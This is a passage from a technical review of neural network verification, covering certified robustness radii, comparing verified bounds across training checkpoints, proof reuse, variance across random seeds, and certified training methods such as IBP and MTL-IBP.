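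Certified accuracy at a single radius can mislead, because the more robust of two networks at one radius may be the less robust at another. At a radius of 0.012, one network was provably robust on all the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%. The order of the images by radius also varied between networks, with an average rank correlation between two networks of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. An image that is easy to attack on one network may therefore be hard to attack on another, so comparisons between networks should use the same images.

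For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, did not reject a log-normal distribution of the radii. This means the logarithms of the radii would follow a bell curve, with most radii small and a few much larger. If this holds in general, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate certified accuracy at any radius. However, the test did reject a log-normal distribution on larger samples of 400 images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of rounded values. But larger samples also make real departures easier to detect, so the log-normal distribution is best treated as an approximation.

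They also found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. However, the average radius was higher on training images for ten networks, typically by 5% to 10%, and the same for the other two. With about 100 images of each kind, the test could easily miss a difference of that size. The consistent direction could be an accident of which images came first in the dataset, since all the networks used the same images.

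### After adversarial training and on harder images

Bosman, Berger and colleagues then repeated the measurements on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered by an attack. One version used PGD and the other used FGSM, a single-step attack. For photographs of German traffic signs, they switched to alpha-beta-CROWN and ordinary binary search. The table shows test results for three fully connected networks. The average refuted radius is the average proved radius plus the average gap.

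| Network | Training | Accuracy | Average radius proved | Average radius refuted | Images with a time-out or error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 76% | 0.031 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Digits | FGSM | 91% | 0.174 | 0.177 | 31% |
| Digits | PGD | 80% | 0.268 | 0.271 | 35% |
| Signs, 6 layers | Ordinary | 80% | 0.008 | 0.013 | 25% |
| Signs, 6 layers | FGSM | 60% | 0.023 | 0.042 | 66% |
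| Signs, 6 layers | PGD | 61% | 0.027 | 0.032 | 67% |
| Signs, 7 layers | Ordinary | 79% | 0.007 | 0.017 | 63% |
| Signs, 7 layers | FGSM | 59% | 0.014 | 0.042 | 76% |
| Signs, 7 layers | PGD | 67% | 0.015 | 0.044 | 85% |

On the digits, adversarial training increased the average radius more than fivefold, and the gaps are far too small to cast doubt on the improvement. But verification also became harder, and time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and to 178 with PGD. The distribution was no longer log-normal.

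The proved radii on the seven-layer sign network also doubled with PGD training. The true average radius is between 0.007 and 0.017 for the ordinary network and between 0.015 and 0.044 for the PGD network. These ranges overlap, so the averages alone don't prove that PGD training helped. The ranges for the six-layer network don't overlap, so the improvement there is clear, at least for the images that each network classifies correctly. The seven-layer PGD network took about seven hours of GPU time per image.

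On CIFAR-10 photographs, the search often produced no answer. For the fully connected network, every query failed on 30% of test images after ordinary training, 51% after FGSM training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman, Berger and colleagues left these networks out of their further analysis.

The verifier had similar trouble with convolutional networks for traffic signs, proving almost nothing above a radius of 0. Those runs produced 6,852 errors and no time-outs, so a longer time limit would not have helped. Each graphics card had only 11 GB of memory, so newer hardware might do better.

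## Comparing checkpoints during training

An engineer tracks a network through training by measuring the bound the same way at every checkpoint and plotting the results. The bound can still fall while the network gets worse, so the engineer needs to record other measurements too.

### A protocol

Before training starts, fix:

- the property, with its input region and decision threshold
- the test inputs, if the property is local
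- the verifier, with its version, settings and random seed
- the time limit per query and the hardware
- the attack, with its number of starting points and steps

Save the first checkpoint before any training, and keep saving after accuracy levels off, because safety can still change then.

The set-up in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) is a good model for the fixed part of the comparison. Le and Cao verified every network on the first 100 test images, using alpha-beta-CROWN. They limited each image to five minutes because the verifier had solved few further problems after that point in the 2025 competition. They also report their hardware, which was one processor core and a quarter of an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Hardware can affect results as well as speed, since the competition found that rounding can make the same query give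 different results on different machines.

The table lists what to record at each checkpoint.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Verified bound or critical radius | The measurement itself |
| Attack value | The true maximum may rise while the bound falls |
| Accuracy on each class | A network that always gives the same answer can have an excellent bound |
| Spread of outputs on fixed inputs | The outputs may only have changed scale |
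| Product of the layers' spectral norms | Larger weights usually loosen the bound |
| Share of unstable units | More unstable units loosen linear bounds |
| Time-outs, errors and time used | The verifier may have reached its limit |

The product of spectral norms is more useful to record than the total size of the weights. If one layer's weights and biases double and the next layer's weights halve, a ReLU network computes the same function, and the product stays the same while the total changes. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), which looks for features that predict how hard a network is to verify, supports two other choices in the table. It uses a relative gap because the scale of the outputs strongly affects the raw gap, and it favors the share of unstable units over their number.

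For local properties, an average radius over correctly classified images covers a different set at each checkpoint, because training changes which images the network classifies correctly. Counting a misclassified image as a radius of 0 keeps the set fixed, but then the average also rises with accuracy. Recording every image's radius and computing averages later is safest.

Verification can take longer than training. With 100 images and a limit of five minutes each, one checkpoint takes up to 8.3 hours at a single radius, and 20 checkpoints take up to a week. A single output bound over one region takes far less time, so it is practical to compute more often.

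### How a falling bound can mislead

Suppose the example network, relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) − 2.5, is an early checkpoint, and that further training turns it into

g(x1, x2) = relu(2·x1) − 1.8

on the same square. (The second hidden unit now has a weight of zero.) At x1 = 1 the output of g is 0.2, so the later network is unsafe. CROWN encloses its one unit, whose input ranges from −2 to 2, under the line x1 + 1. This gives g ≤ x1 − 0.8 ≤ 0.2, which is exact. CROWN's bound for the earlier, safe network is 0.5. A plot of the bound would therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.2 while the true maximum rose from −0.5 to 0.2.

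| Measurement | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| IBP bound | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| CROWN bound | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Semidefinite bound | −0.086 | 0.2 |
| Critical radius at the origin, CROWN | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Critical radius at the origin, true | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Violation rate | 0 | 5% |

Using the critical radius instead of the output bound doesn't help here, because CROWN also orders the radii incorrectly. The bound has improved only because the later network is easier to bound. The later network's single unit reaches its highest value at the end of its range, where CROWN's upper line is exact. The semidefinite bound is tight enough on the earlier network to order the two networks correctly.

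The attack value reveals the problem without a better verifier. A search that reaches the edge x1 = 1 returns −0.5 for the earlier network and 0.2 for the later one, which is above the threshold and falsifies the property. But g is flat on the half of the square where x1 is negative, so a search that starts there returns −1.8. The attack misses the failure half the time with one random start and about once in a thousand runs with ten.

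Since the true maximum lies between the attack value and the verified bound, two checkpoints can be compared with certainty in only two situations:

- The later maximum is lower if the later verified bound is below the earlier attack value.
- The later maximum is higher if the later attack value is above the earlier verified bound.

In the example, the ranges are −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.2. They overlap, so the CROWN bounds don't show which network has the higher maximum, although the attack has already shown that the later one is unsafe. A plot should show both curves, with the area between them shaded.

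### Reusing proofs from one checkpoint to the next

Neighbouring checkpoints often have similar weights, so much of the proof for one may work for the other. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the branch-and-bound tree from the original network's verification. The verifier starts on the updated network with a modified version of that tree instead of a single undivided case, and chooses further splits based on how well earlier ones worked.

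On the example network, the old tree ends in three cases: z1's unit inactive, z1's unit active with z2's inactive, and both active. Suppose the next checkpoint is

relu(1.1·x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) − 2.5

A fresh search with CROWN needs five bounds, because it tries the whole square (0.6) and the half-split case (also 0.6) before it reaches the same three cases. If the verifier starts from the old tree, it completes the proof with three bounds (−0.5, −0.4 and −0.4). It reuses only the list of cases and computes every bound from the new weights, so the result is as sound as a fresh proof.

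*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does something similar for SMT solvers. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first searches the case that contained it. If the old network was safe, the solver tries to reuse the result for each case. This saves time when the weights have changed little. After a large change, few results can be reused, and the solver may need even more searching. Reuse is therefore likely to help most late in training or at a low learning rate, when consecutive checkpoints have similar weights.

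Another approach is to prove the property for many networks at once. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and bounds the output for all weights inside the intervals. Later checkpoints whose weights stay inside the intervals need no further verification. If each of the four weights on the inputs in the example network can vary by up to δ in either direction, the largest possible output is 4δ − 0.5, so one exact proof covers every checkpoint whose weights have moved by at most 0.125. Wider intervals cover more checkpoints but give looser bounds, and in a network with millions of weights the intervals may have to be very narrow. For fine-tuning that changes only the last layer, the paper gives a simpler method that reuses the earlier computation.

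### The limits of proof sharing

A related technique shares proofs between queries about one network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this differs from reusing proofs between networks because the weights never change. The verifier picks a hidden layer and finds a box of values there, called a template, for which it can prove that the network's answer stays correct. For each new query, it computes the ranges of values only up to that layer. If the ranges there fit inside the template, the query is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

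*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this works. A template has to be wide enough to contain many queries but narrow enough to prove the property, and unstable units make it hard to do both. A unit that is unstable in one query is also unstable in every template that contains that query. When different queries make different units unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable units that its bounds can't prove the property. Das and colleagues measure the share of "jointly stable" units, which are stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. A low share predicts that templates will fail, but a high share doesn't guarantee that they will work. On CIFAR-10, some early layers had many jointly stable units and still almost no matches.

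The main tests used 750,000 queries per network, each about changes to a limited number of pixels in one of ten images. An existing method always places one template at each of two fixed layers. It made verification up to 1.91 times as fast where matches were common, and up to 14% slower where they were rare. It never found a match on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Matches were usually more common on networks from certified training, and on one of them 87% of queries matched.

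Das and colleagues then built FastCert, which tries 200 sample queries per image and uses templates only where they seem likely to save time. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average. Where templates were useless, its average slowdown was 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed method. These gains are modest, and even a template that matches every query can save only the work of the layers after it. In a network with seven equally slow layers, that is five-sevenths of the work for a template at layer 2 and one-seventh for a template at layer 6.

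None of these tests reused a template from one checkpoint at another. A template at layer 2 is a statement about the layers after it, so the verifier has to prove it again whenever the weights in those layers change. Reusing a template might still be worthwhile if one new proof then settles thousands of queries.

Reusing proofs can also distort a comparison. If the verifier starts each checkpoint from the previous one's proof, it gets further on later checkpoints than on the first within the same time limit, and their provable thresholds may improve for that reason alone. Reuse can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Bosman, Liu and colleagues in the previous section, reuse between networks cut the average time but slowed about a third of the queries. It is reasonable to use old proofs to scan many checkpoints quickly, as long as the few checkpoints in the final comparison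 are all verified from scratch.

### Random networks and trained ones

The clearest evidence that training affects these measurements is that the gap was much wider after training than before it, for both alpha-CROWN and the semidefinite bound. For each experiment, Soletskyi and Dalrymple created ten networks with random weights and three times as many units in each hidden layer as there were inputs. They measured the gap for untrained networks and for networks trained on the concentric spheres or on the surfaces of two nested boxes. Training stopped at 95% accuracy, or earlier if accuracy no longer improved.

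Theorems about random networks, such as the two in the section on semidefinite programming, may therefore be too optimistic about trained ones. For the same reason, a bound can get looser early in training even if the true maximum stays the same.

Besides a looser relaxation, larger outputs and a less effective attack could have contributed to the wider gaps. Soletskyi and Dalrymple measured the gap in raw output units, and training tends to increase the outputs. The attack draws 256 random points and follows the gradient of the highest output among them, which, as the formula is written, moves only the best point. If training creates more local peaks, this single climb would more often stop at a low one, and the measured gap would grow. The attack probably had a smaller effect than the output scale, because it came close to the true maximum on small networks.

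Large weights also explain why neither bound could verify the classifiers that became perfect and safe through ordinary training. Soletskyi and Dalrymple saw no way to verify such networks except by splitting on every unit.

Large weights can have this effect even if they cancel out. Adding 100·relu(x1) − 100·relu(x1) to the example network, as two separate hidden units, doesn't change the output anywhere, so the true maximum is still −0.5. But CROWN uses an upper line for the first new unit and a lower line for the second, and the two lines don't cancel. Its bound rises from 0.5 to 98.5, and even with the best possible slopes, alpha-CROWN only lowers it to 49.5. A rise like this during training reflects changes in the weights and isn't evidence about safety.

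### Few studies follow a bound through training

Comparing a random network with a trained one covers only the start and end of training, and very few studies measure the checkpoints in between. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues treat verification as a step after a policy has been trained. Soletskyi and Dalrymple plot a bound at every weight update, but their network was being trained to lower that bound.

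For ordinary training, the closest thing to a plot of verified bounds across checkpoints comes from work on the Lipschitz constant, the most a network's output can change per unit of distance in the input. If a network f has Lipschitz constant K, its output within distance ε of a point x0 is at most f(x0) + Kε, so any proven upper limit on K gives a verified output bound. The product of the layers' spectral norms is such a limit. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked this product during training, along with the steepest slope at any training point, which is a lower limit on K.

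In fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits, both limits kept rising until late in training, then levelled off.

| Units per hidden layer | Growth of the lower limit | Growth of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

Khromov and Singh write that the two limits start close together and rapidly drift apart. The difference between them does grow, but the limits' growth factors imply that the ratio of upper to lower rose by only about 5% in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one. The upper limit therefore rose mostly because the networks became steeper, and the bound hardly loosened relative to that steepness. This is another reason to report a relative gap alongside the raw one. The growth was not specific to cross-entropy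 loss, since they saw similar behaviour with squared error.

On deep networks the product is useless as a measurement. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, it was around 10^27 before training began, and it later exceeded the lower limit by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh trust the lower limit more. When they searched for steeper slopes between the 1,000 steepest training images of a similar network, the slopes they found were less than twice as large. But a lower limit from sampled points, like an attack value, proves nothing about safety. Measuring the slope at every ImageNet training image would also take almost as long for one checkpoint as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used a sample of 200,000 images and fewer checkpoints.

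*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training an open problem that only a few studies have begun to explore. The main theory in the review covers how the product of spectral norms changes under the random steps of training. There is no comparable theory for the tighter bounds from CROWN or semidefinite programming, and there is hardly any data on how those bounds change during training.

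### Violation rates and the choice of policy

Measurements taken during training are more common in reinforcement learning, because a single run yields many policies that earn similar rewards and someone has to choose one. These studies mostly record either the violation rate or the safe rate, which is the share of the input region where the policy satisfies the property.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, show why they didn't use a sound verifier to compare checkpoints. Across ten million inputs sampled from one region, their network's output varied by 0.0091. Neurify, a verifier that works with intervals, bounded the output range over the same region at 11, which is about 1,200 times too wide. A bound that loose could easily have hidden a tenfold increase in the true range during training.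 Neurify becomes accurate only after it divides the region into many small boxes.

Their own method also divides the region into boxes, but it estimates the output range in each box by running the network on sampled points. With 20 points, it estimated the range over the whole region as 0.0063, about 30% too narrow. They call the method semi-formal because it can miss violations. On three ACAS Xu properties, its safe rates were within 1% of Neurify's, and it was several times faster.

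This speed made it possible to plot the safe rate throughout training for three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, steering a wheeled robot around obstacles, and moving a robot arm. Each curve averages five runs. The safe rate began high in all three because untrained policies tended to stay still or close to where they started. Such policies are safe but useless, as described in an earlier section, and make a poor baseline for measuring progress. After that, the safe rate roughly followed the reward.

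Late in training, around epoch 25,000, the wheeled robot's safe rate dropped while its success rate stayed high. The robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. Someone who stopped measuring once the task was solved, or who just kept the last checkpoint, would have missed the drop.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) applied a formal verifier to ten robot-navigation policies saved at random points in training. They measured how often each policy drove or turned towards a nearby obstacle. The average violation rate was 76.53% by formal calculation, 76.00% when estimated from 100 random inputs, and 76.17% when estimated from 10,000. The formal calculation took 2 minutes 37 seconds, and the estimates took about 0.05 seconds.

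For violation rates this high, sampling is the sensible way to follow training. The comparison provides little evidence about rates near zero, the ones that matter before deployment. If a policy fails on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 inputs will contain no failure 99% of the time. A practical compromise is to sample at every checkpoint and run a formal verifier on the few policies that look best.

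Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, used formal verification for that final choice. Their policies steer a simulated endoscope through a colon, using the brightness of 16 squares of the camera image. A bright edge means the wall is close, so each of the four properties, one per direction, requires the policy not to steer towards that edge when it is bright and the rest of the image is not. The team trained 5,000 policies from different random starts and kept the most successful ones for verification. The table shows how many policies violated each property, out of 300 trained with a standard method called PPO and 300 with a version that also limits contact with the wall.

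| Property | PPO | PPO with contact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer up | 300 | 221 |
| Don't steer down | 246 | 198 |
| Don't steer left | 80 | 53 |
| Don't steer right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies with no violation | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon 100% of the time in all four test models, so success rates did not reveal these differences. For one PPO policy, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 was enough to turn a safe action into a dangerous one.

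The contact limit reduced violations of every property, but only 3 of the 300 policies (1%) were safe, meaning they passed all four checks. If the four kinds of failure had been independent, about ten would have passed. Perhaps policies often learn to avoid one direction by favouring another. Violation rates would have shown which of the other 297 were nearly safe.

### How much depends on the random seed

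A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. Le and Cao trained ten small networks, differing only in the seed, on MNIST handwritten digits and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified accuracies at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

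They repeated the experiment on detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, and stopped training at 84% accuracy. Here the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.198 points. They also split each set of 100 images in half and measured how well a network's result on one half predicted its result on the other.

| Images | Radius | Average certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
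|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The spread in certified accuracy on the digits is real, since a network that does well on one half of the images nearly always does well on the other. But measuring accuracy at a fixed radius exaggerates the spread. Average certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a spread of only about 0.001, or roughly 15%, in the networks' typical critical radius. Recording each image's critical radius would give a steadier comparison.

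On Mars, much of the spread may come from the small number of images. If ten equally robust networks each had an independent 62% chance of passing each image, their scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The measured standard deviation at a radius of 0.0006 is 5.9 points. Le and Cao conclude from the weak correlations that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones. They may well be right, but scores on two halves of 50 images would correlate weakly anyway if the networks barely differed. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

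Le and Cao compare these spreads with the largest improvements in certified accuracy reported by 11 papers, none of which gave confidence intervals. These ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. This is a good reason to ask for error bars, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas many of the papers used training designed to make networks provable, which may vary less. For Mars, the comparison also relies on the largest of six standard deviations. Its margin over the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points, is barely significant (p = 0.046), and would not be significant after correcting for the choice of the largest standard deviation.

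The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. With ten seeds per method and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 12.9 points, so a difference of less than about 27 points could be chance. With a standard deviation of 5.9 points, that threshold falls to about 5.5 points. The same caution applies to violation rates. In one of Marchesini and colleagues' navigation tasks, the average formal violation rate for turning left towards an obstacle was 0.49 with ordinary PPO and 0.46 with their safety penalty, but the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.10.

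Claims about a training method need error bars across seeds, but claims about one particular network don't. If a verifier proves a bound of −0.1 for a checkpoint, that proof holds whatever the results for other seeds. Showing that training generally lowers the bound requires several runs. The best way to compare checkpoints is to compute the change between the same two training steps in each run and average those changes, because this cancels out differences between seeds that persist throughout training.

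Choosing the best of many seeds is also easier to defend for some properties than for others. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to be tuned on the test images. They are right about local robustness on 100 images, since the winner may rank first only because of the images chosen. The objection doesn't apply to the three safe colonoscopy policies, however many policies the researchers rejected first, because their proofs cover every input in the four regions rather than a sample.

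## Training a network to lower its own bound

Certified training puts a verified bound into the loss, so gradient descent lowers the bound directly. Any resulting proof is as valid as a proof about any other network. But a falling bound is harder to interpret, because training can lower it by making the network easier to bound without changing its worst output.

### How the bound enters the loss

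For a training image and a radius ε, a verifier (usually IBP) finds a number m_i for each wrong class i, such that the correct class's score exceeds that class's score by at least m_i everywhere within ε. The usual cross-entropy formula then takes these worst-case differences in place of the real ones:

verified loss = log(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …)

Cross-entropy falls as each difference grows, so the verified loss is at least as large as the loss at any input in the region. It can be larger than all of these losses even if every m_i is exact, because different wrong classes may have different worst inputs.

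Training on this loss alone from the start works badly, so Gowal and colleagues mixed it with the ordinary loss:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the original schedule, which lowered κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε to its final value over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). At ε = 0 the two losses are identical. Later methods shortened the schedule by using better starting weights and adding a penalty that stabilises the early epochs.

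The verified loss in a training log is a poor record of progress because the schedule enlarges the region during training, which can raise the loss even if the network has improved. Comparing checkpoints requires a separate measurement of each at one fixed radius.

A variant of the example network shows what gradient descent can do with such a loss. Give x2 a weight of b in one unit and −b in the other:

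f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + b·x2) + relu(x1 − b·x2) − 2.5

With b = 1 this is the original network. For any b from 0 to 1, the true maximum on the square is −0.5, because the x2 terms cancel along the edge x1 = 1. The bounds do depend on b:

| b | IBP bound | CROWN bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

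If the whole square belongs to the safe class, the verified loss is log(1 + e^B), where B is the IBP bound. Shrinking b from 1 to 0 lowers this loss from 1.70 to 0.47 and lets IBP prove the network safe, although the network's worst output never changes. But the output also stops depending on x2, so accuracy will fall if the other class differs from the safe class mainly in x2.

Gradient descent would also shrink the weights on x1 and lower the constant, and those changes do reduce the true maximum. The verified loss rewards both kinds of change.

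### Why loose bounds often train better

Networks trained on linear relaxations have usually done worse than networks trained on IBP, even though tighter bounds exaggerate the worst case less. In 2022, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues traced this to the optimisation, which tighter relaxations make harder and less continuous. For example, under CROWN's original rule, the slope of the lower line jumps from 0 to 1 when u passes |l|, so a tiny change in one weight can make the whole bound jump, which does not happen with IBP.

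*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2024) examines how training with IBP affects a network's weights. It defines tightness as the half-width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs, divided by the half-width that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. When both units of the example network are active, the network's tightness is 1/(1 + b), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as b falls from 1 to 0.

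The theory covers networks without ReLUs. With random weights and one hidden layer of 500 units, the expected tightness is about 0.056, so IBP's ranges are about 18 times as wide as they need to be. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and rescaling the starting weights doesn't help.

IBP is exact in a network with one hidden layer only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. The two paths from x2 in the example have opposite signs, so IBP becomes exact only when b reaches 0. In a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, all connected, this condition leaves the signs of only 19 of the 100 input-output pairs free. Mao and colleagues think this restriction is why IBP training reduces accuracy so much. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the IBP loss pushes the weights towards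 higher tightness.

They then measured tightness in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to 2 of its 255 levels. The table compares ordinary IBP training with adversarial training (PGD) and two methods in between. IBP-R adds a small penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around a bad input that an attack found.

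| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

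At the smaller radius, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its intervals are about 30 times too wide. The verifier that runs after training is much tighter than IBP, so it can prove robustness without the network being easy for IBP. At the larger radius the looser network falls behind. (The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original paper, so that comparison is less exact than the others.)

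Training with loose bounds works well partly because they are easy to optimise and partly because training changes the network until the bounds are no longer loose.

Later work has narrowed the case against tight bounds. Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, which can shift gradually from its tighter bounds to plain intervals during training. On CIFAR-10, it did best at 8/255 when it ended on almost pure intervals, but at 2/255 it did better when it kept more of the tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also cites attempts to fix the optimisation by smoothing the loss, and recent evidence that networks trained through tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

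### Accuracies in 2026

Most of the best current methods mix a verified loss with an adversarial loss, which is the ordinary loss at the worst input that an attack finds. The simplest of these is MTL-IBP:

loss = α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

Setting α to 1 gives IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. The adversarial loss may underestimate the worst case, so the mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier produces the proofs after training.

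Two newer methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design whose behaviour the new network partly copies. De Palma's CC-Dist copies the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which copies the teacher's class probabilities. Copying probabilities gives the score differences a finite target, whereas cross-entropy with plain labels always rewards larger differences.

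The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The figures for the two competition networks come from Ladner and colleagues, and the rest from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
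| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier tuning | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| The same, wider network | 85.4 / 60.3 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 41.9 / 28.4 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

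At 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has barely improved. The best of them is about half a percentage point above plain IBP. SortNet does much better, but it isn't a ReLU network. Its design limits how fast any output can change with the input.

At 2/255, the results don't show which competition network is more robust, only that the wider one is harder to verify. Its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If all of those images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. At 8/255, the time-outs are about 1.3% for both networks, so a faster verifier could add little to their certified accuracy.

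The competition used 60 of the 60,000 queries behind these figures. It included 18 that alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

### One setting per method

Each entry in the table describes one setting of one method. Kaulen and colleagues object to reporting only one setting, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and a researcher can choose the setting where a new method looks best. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both accuracies, using 300 trials per method on each benchmark.

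Older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was almost 6 points higher than the best published result. One reason is that other researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary to the verified loss, a step that proved important in the search. No method was best in every setting. At the two smaller radii, SABR was generally best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, while at 8/255 the differences were small.

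Their more serious complaint is that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse in every case. Training on fewer images could explain some of that loss, but published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

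Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

Random seeds seem to matter much less for these networks than for the ordinarily trained ones in the previous section. De Palma trained six networks per method. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy was 64.43% with the teacher and 63.51% without it, and the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.25 points. The standard deviation between seeds was therefore roughly 0.3 points, so a one-point improvement is detectable. At 8/255, the difference was 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

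### Training against a semidefinite bound

Soletskyi and Dalrymple train against one bound for a whole region, whereas the methods described so far bound the output over a small region around each training image. They minimise the classification loss on the concentric spheres while requiring the semidefinite bound over the inner ball to be at most 0.

Solving a semidefinite program from scratch after every weight update would be slow, so they improve the proof and the network together. In the dual problem, any multipliers λ for which Aᵀ(λ) − C is positive semidefinite prove the bound a·λ + c. The scheme adds a positive semidefinite matrix S that should equal Aᵀ(λ) − C and puts a price on any difference between them. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates one group of variables at a time:

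1. Solve a linear system for the best λ, with everything else fixed.
2. Update S by computing the eigenvalues of its target matrix and replacing the negative ones with 0.
3. Adjust the prices according to the remaining difference between S and Aᵀ(λ) − C.
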